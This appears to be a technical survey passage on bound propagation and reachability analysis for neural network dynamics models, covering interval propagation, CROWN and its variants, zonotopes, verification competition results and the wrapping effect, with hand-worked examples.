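# Bound propagation and reachability analysis for neural network dynamics models

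## Trained dynamics models and sets of possible next states

A neural network dynamics model is a trained network f that predicts the next state of a system from its current state x and the action u:

x′ = f(x, u)

The state is a list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, such as a drone's position, tilt and speed. The action is whatever the controller can set, such as rotor thrust. Given one state and one action, the network predicts one next state. Bound propagation methods take a whole set of states and compute a set guaranteed to contain every prediction the network could make from them. Reachability analysis repeats this step after step to find all the states the model can reach.

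Engineers have traditionally derived dynamics models by hand from the laws of motion. Wei and Liu (2021), in *Safe Control with Neural Network Dynamic Models*, point out that this is slow and difficult for complex systems, and sometimes impossible, which is why many projects now learn the model from data. Their examples range from robots to virtual models of video games. The network often predicts only the state's rate of change, so the next state is x′ = x + N(x, u)·dt, where N is the network and dt is the length of a time step. Learned models are harder to interpret than hand-derived ones, because nobody can tell which states a model will avoid by looking at several thousand weights.

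A planner uses the model to predict the results of actions before taking them. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) defines this task as finding the action sequence with the lowest total cost, where each next state is xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ). *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning* (Shen and Chou, 2026) applies this kind of search to a robot that pushes a T-shaped block and to a quadrotor. The planner samples many action sequences, rolls the model forward along each one, scores the results, passes the first few actions of the best plan to a low-level controller and then plans again. Because the robot's sensors are imperfect, the true starting state may lie anywhere in a small box around the estimate, and a plan that looks safe from the centre of the box may be unsafe from its edge.

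### What sampled trajectories leave open

An obvious check is to draw thousands of starting states from the box, run the model on each and look for a trajectory that goes wrong. Finding one proves that the model can go wrong from the box, though not that the real system can. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, call this search falsification and describe it as easier than verification, because it can succeed without being exhaustive. Finding no bad trajectory doesn't prove that none exists, because infinitely many states lie between the samples and the network may treat any of them differently. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, make the same point about neural networks in general, and add that the untested inputs may include ones that occur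 often in use.

The gap widens quickly with the number of state variables. Shen and Chou test their method on a 72-variable model of six coupled drones. Even if only each drone's three position and three velocity coordinates are uncertain, the starting box has 2³⁶ corners, about 69 billion, whereas their dense sampling used 100,000 points.

Samples can support a proof if something else limits how much the model can vary between them. Wei and Liu use this approach with a safety index φ, which is zero or less in safe states. Suppose that φ changes by at most k_φ per unit of distance, that the network's output changes by at most k_f per unit of distance, and that every state of interest lies within a distance δ of some sample. If the same action is applied to two states δ apart, the next states are at most δ + k_f·δ·dt apart, and their values of φ differ by at most k_φ(1 + k_f·dt)δ. So if every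 sample has an action whose next state has φ at or below −k_φ(1 + k_f·dt)δ, every state of interest has a safe action. The proof requires the bounds k_φ and k_f to hold for all states, which sampling cannot establish.

### The exact reachable set

What the planner needs is the set of all states the model can be in after t steps. This is the reachable set Rₜ, and a recursion defines it. R₀ is the set of possible starting states, and for a fixed plan u₀, u₁, …

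Rₜ₊₁ = { f(x, uₜ) : x ∈ Rₜ }

If the analysis must cover every permitted sequence of actions rather than one plan, u also ranges over all permitted actions. If a controller π chooses the action from the state, f(x, π(x)) replaces f(x, uₜ). In each case, Rₜ contains exactly the states that some permitted trajectory reaches at step t.

The recursion is much harder to compute than to write down. Many networks use the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) recalls that such a network maps a set with flat faces to a finite collection of such sets. An exact answer therefore exists in principle for a fixed number of steps, but the number of sets can grow very quickly. Even for one pass through the network, deciding whether some input from a given region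 is mapped into a target region is NP-complete, meaning that no known algorithm is fast on every instance. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) shows that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single layer and a single output.

With no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can decide for every network whether it ever reaches a given state. Schilling and Zimmermann prove this by building a network with three inputs and three outputs that carries out one instruction of a two-counter machine, a minimal computer with two registers and a program counter. The output of one pass becomes the next state, so the network is a dynamics model. It reaches the state that encodes "stop" exactly when the program halts, and no algorithm can decide halting for every such program. The result holds even when there is only one starting state.

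### Enclosing the set instead

Verification tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that contains the exact one and is usually larger but easier to compute. An over-approximation is sound if it leaves out no reachable state, and tight if it adds few unreachable ones. Only soundness matters for the validity of a proof, but a sound set can be too loose to be useful, as the set of all conceivable states always is.

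*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) pairs soundness with completeness, which requires every state in the computed set to be reachable. A set of sampled trajectories is complete but not sound, so the exact reachable set lies between the sampled set and a certified one. On the drone swarm, after 100 steps, Shen and Chou's certified sets were on average 1.37 times as wide in the position coordinates as the sampled ones, so the exact sets cannot be much smaller than the certified ones. The gap was larger on a ten-joint robot arm, where the spread of the arm's tip along one axis was 0.48 by sampling and 0.84 by the basic certified method. The exact spread could lie anywhere between those two figures.

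To get from one step to many, it helps to treat the enclosure as a model in its own right. A set-valued model F takes a set of states X and an action u and returns a set such that

f(x, u) ∈ F(X, u) for every x in X.

If X₀ contains R₀ and Xₜ₊₁ = F(Xₜ, uₜ) at each step, then Xₜ contains Rₜ for every t. The proof is by induction, and the case t = 0 holds by the choice of X₀. If the claim holds at step t, then any state y in Rₜ₊₁ equals f(x, uₜ) for some x in Rₜ. Since x is also in Xₜ, y is in F(Xₜ, uₜ) = Xₜ₊₁. Every trajectory of the network therefore stays inside the computed sequence of sets, which Li and colleagues call a reachable tube.

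The induction proves that each computed set contains every state the system can reach at that step, but it doesn't limit how much larger the set can be. Any unreachable states that F adds at one step become part of the input to the next, and F computes successors for them too. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses the term "excess conservatism" for the coarse sets that can result.

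### Building a set-valued model from the network

A computer cannot store an arbitrary infinite set, so F has to work with sets that have a short description. Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for analysing computer programs, supplies the recipe. It needs a family of shapes, a definition of which points each shape stands for, and a rule for every operation in the network that turns an input shape into an output shape. The rule is sound if the output shape contains the result of the operation for every point in the input shape. Three families recur in work on neural networks:

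- A box gives a lower and an upper bound for each coordinate separately.
- A zonotope is a centre point plus a sum of fixed directions, each scaled by a number between −1 and 1; in the plane it looks like a parallelogram or a many-sided figure with parallel opposite sides.
- A polyhedron is any region that linear inequalities cut out.

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) explains that a sound rule for one operation followed by a sound rule for the next is sound for the two together. The reasoning is the same as in the induction above, with layers in place of time steps. It is therefore enough to prove that the rules for weighted sums, ReLU and the few other operations that networks use are sound, without a separate proof for each trained network.

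A model small enough to work by hand shows both the method and its cost. Let the state be a single number, with no action, and let

f(x) = x − ½·relu(x).

The update x − ½ relu(x) halves a positive state and leaves a negative one unchanged. From the starting set [0, 1], the exact reachable sets are [0, ½], [0, ¼] and so on, shrinking toward zero. In one dimension, box propagation uses intervals. ReLU never decreases, so its bounds come from the two endpoints: relu(x) lies in [0, 1], and ½ relu(x) lies in [0, ½]. Interval subtraction takes the lowest value minus the highest and the highest minus the lowest, which gives [0 − ½, 1 − 0] = [−½, 1], three times as wide as the exact set. The second step gives [−1, 1] and the third [−1½, 1], while the exact set keeps shrinking.

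The subtraction rule treats x and relu(x) as unrelated, although both come from the same state. Reaching the bound of −½ would require x to be 0 in one term and 1 in the other. In a starker example from Albarghouthi, a network that computes x − x, and so always returns 0, gets the bounds [−1, 1] from the same starting interval. A zonotope records that the two terms share a source, so they cancel exactly. Keeping this record takes memory and time, and polyhedra require more of both because finding a single upper bound requires solving an optimisation problem. Singh and colleagues describe this trade-off between computation and precision as the central design problem for network verifiers. Much of the field has settled on a restricted kind of linear bound, of which CROWN is the best-known example.

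### What counts as a safety proof

Suppose some states are unsafe, such as those where a drone is below a certain height or two vehicles are less than a metre apart. If none of the computed sets X₀, …, X_T overlaps the unsafe set, then no exact reachable set does either, and the model cannot enter an unsafe state at any step up to T. For boxes, checking for overlap only requires comparing their bounds. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) certifies a starting state only if every computed set stays within the safe region and the last one also lies inside the goal.

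In the one-dimensional example, if the unsafe states are those above 1, the proof succeeds for all time because the computed upper bound is 1 at every step. This is consistent with the undecidability result, which only rules out a method that works in every case. If the unsafe states are instead those at or below −¾, the proof fails at the second step, where the computed set [−1, 1] overlaps them. No trajectory from [0, 1] ever becomes negative, so the overlap consists entirely of states that the interval rules added.

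Showing that a system is unsafe requires an actual starting state whose trajectory enters the unsafe set. An over-approximation does not supply one, so a failed proof leaves open whether the system is safe. Li and colleagues' verifier therefore returns one of three results: verified, falsified or unknown. It first runs a gradient-based search for a counterexample, computes bounds if it finds none, and returns "unknown" if neither step settles the question before time runs out. A planner usually has to reject a plan when the result is "unknown", so loose bounds reduce performance even where safety is unaffected.

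### Why verifiers need such models

Interest comes partly from robotics and partly from proposals for AI systems that carry proofs of safety. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose three components: a world model, hand-written or learned, that describes how the AI system affects its surroundings; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification relative to the world model. They argue that testing alone cannot give this assurance. A car that drives a million miles without intervention probably fails less than once in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may start to behave differently around such cars. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months before release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day.

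Under their definition, the world model should cover all the effects relevant to the specification, and these should be "conservatively overapproximated" where feasible. A set-valued model can express such an overapproximation. It also suits their suggestion to model people by allowing a set of possible behaviours and having the verifier check each one.

Dalrymple and colleagues also rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety they would provide. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1, while level 4 requires a model formally verified as a sound abstraction of physical law. Applying bound propagation to a level 1 model does not raise its level, because the method proves containment only for the network's predictions, not for the physical system.

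One objection to the programme is that the world is too complicated for any model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would itself show that accurate prediction is possible. They may be right about prediction, but the hardness results above give some reason to doubt that a verifier could handle a model that accurate.

Three kinds of error limit how useful a set-valued model is. Relaxation error is the extra width from replacing a nonlinear function with simple bounds, such as the constants 0 and 1 used for relu(x) in the example. The wrapping effect is the width added at every step by enclosing a rotated or bent set in a simple shape. Manganaris and colleagues attribute the rapidly compounding errors of early tools to this effect. Better computation can reduce both, but not model error, which is the difference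 between the network's prediction and what the real system does. Shen and Chou state that their guarantees hold with respect to the learned dynamics, and a tight, sound enclosure of a wrong prediction can still exclude the real system's state.

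## Bounding one step of the network: intervals and CROWN

The width of a set-valued model's output after one step depends on the shapes used to represent sets and the rules used to propagate them. Interval bound propagation (IBP) requires the least computation. It passes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron through the network, layer by layer. CROWN (2018) finds one linear function of the input that lies above the network's output everywhere in the starting box and another that lies below it. This takes more computation than IBP but usually gives narrower bounds, because linear functions preserve relations between neurons that intervals lose.

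### Interval bound propagation

A layer of a network computes weighted sums, Wx + b, and then applies an activation function such as ReLU to each sum. Describe the input box by its centre c and its half-widths r, so that coordinate i lies between cᵢ − rᵢ and cᵢ + rᵢ. The weighted sums then lie in the box with

centre Wc + b and half-width |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. Moving input j by at most rⱼ moves sum i by at most |Wᵢⱼ|rⱼ, and in the worst case all the inputs push the sum in the same direction. For example, take the sum 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 with x₁ in [0, 1] and x₂ in [1, 3]. The centre is 2(½) − 3(2) + 1 = −4 and the half-width is 2(½) + 3(1) = 4, which gives [−8, 0]. Both ends are attainable, because each corresponds to a corner of the input box.

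Tanh and the sigmoid, like ReLU, never decrease, so applying either function σ to the interval [l, u] gives [σ(l), σ(u)], which is again exact. For functions that both rise and fall, such as the sine, the bounds also depend on the function's values at any turning points inside the interval.

Each of these operations is exact for a single neuron, but the bounds on a whole network can be very loose because a box records a range for each neuron and no relations between neurons. This is the same dependency problem that gave the interval [−1, 1] instead of 0 for x − x on [0, 1].

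The same loss appears in the formula for two linear layers W₁ and W₂ with no activation between them. IBP gives a half-width of |W₂||W₁|r, while the exact half-width is |W₂W₁|r. IBP takes absolute values before multiplying the matrices, which prevents positive and negative weights from cancelling. In a real network, the matrices can't be multiplied in advance because there are ReLUs between the layers.

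For dynamics models of the form x′ = x + N(x, u)·dt, IBP adds the width of x to dt times the width of N(x, u), so no coordinate's interval can become narrower in a step, whatever the network has learned. IBP therefore can't show that a model of a damped pendulum pulls every state toward rest, even if it does.

### Two lines around a ReLU

Linear relaxation avoids some of this loss by replacing each ReLU with linear functions, which can still cancel in later layers. Let p be a neuron's preactivation, the weighted sum that enters the ReLU, and suppose that p lies in [l, u]. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU changes nothing and its output is p. If u ≤ 0, its output is 0. Such neurons are stable and need no approximation. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, and two lines enclose it:

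αp ≤ ReLU(p) ≤ u(p − l)/(u − l), for any α in [0, 1].

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). ReLU is convex, so its graph never rises above this line. The lower line is valid because αp is at most p when p is positive and at most 0 when p is negative.

The upper line is furthest from the ReLU at p = 0, where the gap is −ul/(u − l). On [−1, 1] the gap is ½, and on [−½, ½] it is ¼. The quality of the relaxation therefore depends on how tightly the method bounds each preactivation.

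The slope α can be chosen freely. The area between the two lines is ½(u − l)(u − α(u + l)), which is smallest at α = 1 if u is greater than −l and at α = 0 if u is less than −l. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* that most methods minimise this area, although the lines that minimise it for one neuron may not give the tightest bound on the network's output.

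Similar lines exist for other operations. On an interval where the sine curve bends only one way, the chord bounds it on one side and a tangent on the other. For a product xy with x ≥ l_x and y ≥ l_y, the inequality (x − l_x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0 multiplies out to

xy ≥ l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y,

and the other bounds on x and y yield three similar inequalities. These rules matter when a dynamics model combines a network with hand-written physics, such as thrust multiplied by the sine of a tilt angle.

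### Backward substitution

CROWN combines the lines for individual neurons into a linear bound on the whole network. Take a network with L hidden layers, where z₀ = x is the input, pₖ = Wₖzₖ₋₁ + bₖ are the preactivations of layer k, and zₖ = ReLU(pₖ) are its outputs. Let F be one coordinate of the predicted next state. An upper bound on F takes five steps:

1. Start at the output, where F = aᵀz_L + d holds exactly. Here a is the row of output weights for the chosen coordinate and d is its bias.
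2. Go back through the ReLUs. If a neuron's coefficient in a is positive, a larger neuron value makes F larger, so substitute the neuron's upper line. If the coefficient is negative, a smaller neuron value makes F larger, so substitute the lower line. The result is a linear function of the preactivations that is never below F.
3. Go back through the weighted sums by substituting W_L z_(L−1) + b_L for p_L and collecting terms. This step is exact, and contributions from different neurons can cancel in it.
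4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the input remains, which gives F ≤ aᵀx + d for every x in the box, with new values of a and d.
5. Find the largest value of this linear function on the box by setting each input to its upper limit where its coefficient is positive and to its lower limit where it is negative.

For an input box with centre c and half-widths r, the upper bound on F is aᵀc + |a|ᵀr + d. The lower bound uses the opposite line in step 2 and ends with aᵀc − |a|ᵀr + d. Both bounds are sound because each substitution can only raise the upper bound or lower the lower one. The last step uses the same interval formula as IBP, but CROWN applies it only once, after combining coefficients that may cancel.

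Step 2 needs the range [l, u] of every hidden preactivation. Li and colleagues obtain it by running the same procedure on the part of the network that ends at that neuron. The recursion stops at the first layer, whose preactivations depend only on the input box. IBP can supply these ranges with less computation, but wider ranges lead to looser lines.

The starting row a can represent a linear combination of output coordinates. To bound the gap between two vehicles, an engineer can set a to the difference between their two output rows, which usually gives a narrower interval than bounding each output separately and subtracting the intervals.

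The auto_LiRPA library extends the method from layered networks to any computation graph, a diagram of elementary operations and the values passed between them. If several operations use the same value, the backward pass adds their coefficients for it before going further back. In x + N(x, u)·dt, the state x therefore gets a coefficient of 1 from the direct path plus dt times some coefficient from the path through N. If the second contribution is negative, the output interval can be narrower than the input interval. For the earlier model x − ½ relu(x) on [0, 1], the ReLU is stable and the total coefficient is 1 − ½ = ½, so CROWN returns the exact set [0, ½], whereas interval propagation returned [−½, 1].

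### A one-dimensional example

A network with one input and two hidden neurons is small enough to bound by hand:

y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), for x in [−1, 1].

When x is between −1 and 0, the second ReLU is 0 and y = x + 1, which rises from 0 to 1. When x is positive, y = (x + 1) − x = 1. So the true range is [0, 1].

IBP bounds x + 1 by [0, 2], which the ReLU leaves unchanged. For x itself, the ReLU maps the interval [−1, 1] to [0, 1]. Subtracting the second result from the first gives [0 − 1, 2 − 0] = [−1, 2], which is three times as wide as the true range.

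In CROWN, the neuron with preactivation x + 1 is stable, because its range is [0, 2], so its output is exactly x + 1. The other neuron has the range [−1, 1] and is unstable, so αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2. It enters y with the coefficient −1. The upper bound on y therefore uses its lower line, and the lower bound on y uses its upper line:

y ≤ (x + 1) − αx = 1 + (1 − α)x

y ≥ (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 = (x + 1)/2

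On [−1, 1], the lower bound is smallest at x = −1, where it is 0. The upper bound is largest at x = 1, where it is 2 − α. CROWN therefore returns [0, 2] with α = 0 and the exact range [0, 1] with α = 1.

Since u = −l, the area between the lines is 1 for every α, so the area rule does not determine which slope to use. The slope α = 1 is better because −αx can then cancel the x in the other term, and this cancellation depends on the whole network.

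### Forward propagation and zonotopes

We can also carry linear bounds forward, computing for every neuron a lower and an upper linear function of the network's input. This gives the same bounds as backward substitution when there is one hidden layer, as in the example above, but can give looser bounds when there are more.

Let z = ReLU(x) on [−1, 1], and let the next layer compute z + 1 and z. Both are non-negative, so that layer's ReLUs leave them unchanged. Let the output be their difference, which is always 1. With α = 0, forward propagation bounds z between 0 and (x + 1)/2. For the output's lower bound, it subtracts the upper function of z from the lower function of z + 1. For the upper bound, it subtracts the lower function of z from the upper function of z + 1. The resulting interval is [0, 2]. Backward substitution adds the coefficients of z, +1 and −1, and gets 0 before it needs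 to replace z with a linear bound, so it returns exactly 1.

Zonotope propagation also moves forward, but with a single expression per neuron. Symbols such as ε₁ stand for the numbers between −1 and 1 that scale the zonotope's directions, so the input becomes x = ε₁. For an unstable ReLU, the usual rule places two parallel lines around the graph, both with the slope of the chord, and adds a new symbol for the position between them. On [−1, 1] this gives

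ReLU(x) = ¼ + ½ε₁ + ¼ε₂.

In the one-dimensional example, the zonotope for y = (1 + ε₁) − ReLU(x) is ¾ + ½ε₁ − ¼ε₂, which ranges over [0, 1½]. CROWN returns the same interval with α = ½, the slope of the chord. Bounding ReLU(x) between the slope-1 lines x and x + 1 would give the exact range, [0, 1], so the choice of slope affects zonotope bounds too.

In the two-layer case, z + 1 and z contain the same symbols, so the zonotope for their difference is exactly 1. A zonotope also shows how coordinates of the next state that share a symbol vary together, which separate upper and lower bounds on each coordinate do not. However, each unstable neuron adds a symbol that later layers must carry.

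### Optimised slopes

Every α between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so a search for the best α can stop at any time and still return a valid bound. α-CROWN searches by gradient descent. It computes an upper bound, differentiates it with respect to all the slopes, adjusts them, moves any slope outside [0, 1] back to the nearest end, and repeats. In the one-dimensional example, the upper bound is 2 − α, whose derivative is −1, so descent increases α until it reaches 1.

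In a larger network, each unstable neuron has its own slope, and different output bounds may need different slopes. The slopes in early layers also affect the ranges [l, u] of later neurons. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes how the verifier α,β-CROWN optimises the intermediate and final bounds together.

The slopes are worth optimising because any looseness in the bound comes mainly from the lines, and little comes from backward substitution. Kern and colleagues note that, under mild conditions, backward substitution returns the same bound as a linear programming solver given the same two lines per neuron, and is much faster. With the preactivation ranges fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as a linear program that imposes both lower lines, 0 and p, at once.

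Smooth activation functions are harder to handle because the line must move when its slope changes. GELU, which many language models use, and Swish are two common examples. For an upper line of slope m, Kern and colleagues compute the smallest safe offset

b(m) = max of f(x) − mx over x in [l, u],

and use the corresponding minimum for a lower line. For tanh and the sigmoid, it is enough to check the ends of the interval and the points where the curve has slope m. For functions without such a formula, the method first encloses the curve between piecewise linear functions, once, and then optimises the slopes against those. This takes 154 lines of code, compared with 1,340 for the same functions in α-CROWN. In the most favourable experiment, it verified 7.8 times as many properties as earlier methods.

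### Branching on neurons

If the bounds are still too loose, a verifier can split an unstable neuron into two cases, p ≥ 0 and p ≤ 0. The ReLU is linear in each case, so that neuron no longer needs a relaxation. A property holds if the verifier can prove it in both cases.

In the one-dimensional example, splitting ReLU(x) gives y = 1 when x ≥ 0 and y = x + 1 when x ≤ 0. In the second case, x + 1 still reaches 2 over the whole box [−1, 1], so the bound improves only if the calculation uses the condition x ≤ 0. With a single input, we can shrink the box to [−1, 0], but in a real network the condition concerns a hidden neuron, and the inputs that satisfy it don't generally form a box.

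β-CROWN includes the condition as a penalty. Since −x is at least 0 in this case, adding any non-negative multiple of it keeps the upper bound valid:

y ≤ (x + 1) + β(−x) = 1 + (1 − β)x, for any β ≥ 0.

With β = 1 the bound is exactly 1. In general, each split neuron has its own β, which changes that neuron's coefficient during the backward pass. Gradient descent optimises the α and β values together. The extra work per pass is small, so a graphics processor can bound many cases in parallel.

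Splitting k unstable neurons can produce 2ᵏ cases. Branch and bound keeps the number down by splitting further only where the current bound is inconclusive, though the worst case remains exponential. Verifiers can split the input box instead of neurons, which often works better when a model has few inputs.

Recent work tries to make each split more effective. One approach adds cutting planes, which are extra linear inequalities that rule out combinations of neuron states. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues) uses linear constraints to discard parts of the input box and tighten the intermediate bounds. The α,β-CROWN team reports that this method reduces both the problem size and the running time by more than half when verifying that a neural network controller is stable.

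### The limit of single-neuron relaxation

Some looseness remains even with the best slopes, because the lines describe each neuron separately. Two neurons are enough to show it:

z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

When both inputs lie in [−1, 1], the true maximum of z₁ + z₂ is 2. If both neurons are active, the sum is 2x₁, which is at most 2, and if only one is active, the sum is also at most 2.

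Each preactivation ranges over [−2, 2], so each neuron's upper line is half its preactivation plus 1. Adding the two lines gives z₁ + z₂ ≤ x₁ + 2, which reaches 3 at x₁ = 1. Both neurons have positive coefficients, so the bound uses only upper lines, which have no α to optimise. Each upper line is the tightest linear upper bound over the whole interval. A linear programming solver would also return 3, because at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 the relaxation allows both neurons to equal 1½ at once, although each actually equals 1.

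Researchers call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. Branching can overcome it, and in this example three cases are enough to prove the bound of 2. Multi-neuron relaxation is an alternative that adds inequalities involving several neurons at once, such as z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2. Generating these inequalities for every group of neurons takes a lot of computation. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) therefore generate them only for a few neurons, which they select with rules designed for choosing where to branch. They added the method to the verifier Marabou and tested it on fully connected networks that classify handwritten digits. It solved 49% more queries than the original Marabou in 17% less time.

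Semidefinite relaxations also constrain products of neuron values. A ReLU output z with preactivation p satisfies z ≥ 0, z ≥ p and z(z − p) = 0. Linear bounds can only approximate the last equation, because it is quadratic. A semidefinite relaxation introduces a matrix to represent all the pairwise products and requires it to be positive semidefinite, as every actual matrix of such products is. The number of unknowns grows with the square of the number of neurons, and the computation per iteration of a standard solver grows with the cube.

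*(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) tightens the standard semidefinite relaxation by also requiring the matrix entries to be non-negative. For the two neurons above, this condition leaves a strictly smaller set of possible values of z₁ and z₂. On a network with two inputs and ten hidden neurons, the method matched the exact answer in 95% of queries. The direct version ran out of memory on a network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons each. A faster version searches over a much smaller set of matrices but may stop at a local optimum, which isn't a valid bound, so a separate calculation has to certify the result. That calculation currently requires solving a semidefinite problem as large as the original one. The approach is therefore far from practical for a dynamics model with hundreds of neurons.

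### Cost

The computation needed to bound one step depends on the number of layers L, the number of neurons per layer n and the number of inputs n₀. The table gives rough multiplication counts and compares the results on the one-dimensional example.

| Method | What it computes | Approximate cost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | An interval for each neuron | 2Ln² | [−1, 2] |
| Forward linear bounds | Two linear functions of the input for each neuron | A small multiple of Ln²n₀ | [0, 2] with α = 0 |
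| Zonotope | An expression with a symbol for each input and each earlier unstable neuron | Up to about L²n³/2 | [0, 1½] |
| CROWN | A backward pass for each bound, including those on hidden neurons | About L²n³ | [0, 2] with α = 0 |
| α-CROWN | CROWN with optimised slopes | CROWN times the number of gradient steps | [0, 1] |
| β-CROWN | α-CROWN in each branch | α-CROWN times the number of cases | [0, 1] |

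A single backward pass takes about as much computation as a gradient, according to Li and colleagues. The total computation grows with the square of the number of layers because every hidden neuron needs its own bounds. For three layers of 256 neurons, the formulas give about 0.4 million multiplications for IBP and 150 million for CROWN, and a graphics processor can do either in well under a second. Forward linear bounds suit dynamics models with few state variables because the computation they require grows with n₀ instead of n.

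### Verifiers in 2025 and 2026

The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) gives the best public comparison of these methods. Each problem consists of a network, a set of inputs, a property of the outputs and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for an incorrect result. The organisers scale the points so that each benchmark (a group of problems) counts equally.

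α,β-CROWN, which combines the methods above, has won every year since 2021. In 2025 it scored 1,566.9 points, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and the zonotope-based PyRAT with 1,228.4. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, concluded that the best tools were converging on linear bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors.

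The 2026 results fit that description. In the main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, a newcomer that combines zonotopes, optimised slopes and branch and bound, came a close second with 3,108. Its two developers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

Much of this success depends on branching. The entry SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples and then runs CROWN and α-CROWN without branching, produced 544 proofs, about a quarter as many as α,β-CROWN. The comparison is somewhat unfair to plain CROWN, because the designers of some image benchmarks had removed the problems it could already solve. But the gap also appears on ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs, where SuperSimple proved 54 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 139. Agate, which uses only IBP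 but repeatedly splits the input box, proved 85.

Cersyve is the benchmark in these results closest to dynamics models. Its networks combine a system's dynamics, a controller and a function meant to certify safety, and the properties must hold for every state in a bounded region. α,β-CROWN proved six of the 12 problems and found counterexamples to the other six. SuperSimple also found six counterexamples but proved none of the problems. With such a large input set, many neurons are likely to be unstable over wide ranges, where single-neuron relaxations are weakest.

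These results don't apply directly to reachability analysis. A competition tool only has to return a yes or no answer and may have minutes to do so; the limit for ACAS Xu was 116 seconds. A planner needs numerical bounds for many candidate actions, often several times a second. For a planner, the quality of the bounds from one CROWN pass or a few α-CROWN iterations may matter more than the number of problems a verifier eventually solves.

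Rounding is also a problem, because the soundness proofs assume exact arithmetic and most tools use floating-point numbers. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. Since 2026 they have checked counterexamples in a fixed software environment. A counterexample that meets the output condition only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ still earns full points, but it cannot overturn another tool's proof. Software bugs are another risk. In 2026 the organisers recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT and one for α,β-CROWN.

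Outward rounding solves the rounding problem by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022), in *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, combine it with arbitrary-precision arithmetic to bound how quickly a network's output can change, but they acknowledge that their method does not scale to large networks. PyRAT accounts for floating-point error when it runs on an ordinary processor. If a tool does not account for this error, a safety margin much larger than the likely rounding error is a sensible precaution, but not a proof.

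## Why the bounds widen over repeated steps

Bounds that are exact for one step can be too wide to be useful after ten. A recursive analysis bounds one step at a time and uses each output box as the next input. Replacing a rotated or bent set with a box adds width, and this added width, called the wrapping effect, compounds from step to step.

Ramon Moore, who pioneered interval arithmetic in the 1960s, observed that simple interval methods for differential equations can produce bounds that are far too wide, even on easy problems. Rudolf Lohner later developed the best-known remedy and, in 2001, showed how common this overestimation is. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (Revol, 2022) lists some of Lohner's examples, including discrete dynamical systems, difference equations and automatic differentiation. Lohner treated repeated multiplication by a matrix as the typical case, and it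 is also the easiest to work through by hand.

### A square that turns and shrinks

Let the state have two coordinates, and let the model be x′ = Ax, where A rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by a factor of 0.9:

x₁′ = 0.636(x₁ − x₂)

x₂′ = 0.636(x₁ + x₂)

A ReLU network can compute this map exactly on any region where all its neurons are stable. The starting set is the square of half-width 1 centered at the origin.

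After one step the true set is a diamond whose corners lie on the axes, 0.9√2 = 1.27 from the origin. The smallest box around it has half-width 1.27 and twice the diamond's area. This box includes the unreachable corner (1.27, 1.27), which the second step maps to (0, 1.62), so the next box has half-width 1.62. The true set after two steps is an upright square again, with half-width 0.81.

| Step | True half-width | Half-width of the recursive box | Ratio |
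|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.27 | 1.27 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 1.62 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.656 | 2.62 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 11.2 | 32 |

After ten steps, the true half-width is 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349, while the recursively computed half-width is (0.9√2)¹⁰ = 11.2. CROWN would return the same boxes, because each step is linear and the bounds on each coordinate are already exact. All the extra width comes from replacing the diamond with a box at each step.

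Shorter time steps widen the bounds further. Rotating a square by an angle θ multiplies the width of its bounding box by |cos θ| + |sin θ|. In Moore's original example, the square rotates without changing size. Zhang and Yap (2026), in *Covers for Initial Value Problem*, calculate that eight turns of 45 degrees widen its box from 0.1 to 1.6. If the same full turn takes 100 steps, the box widens by a factor of about 366 instead of 16. The factor approaches e^(2π), or about 535, as the steps get shorter. Dynamics models often need short time steps for accuracy, so a recursive analysis with boxes can give its loosest bounds on an accurate model.

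### Why signs matter

For a linear model with matrix A and a starting box with half-widths r, the exact half-widths after t steps are |Aᵗ|r. Bounding recursively gives |A|ᵗr, which can be larger for the same reason that IBP bounds loosen across consecutive linear layers.

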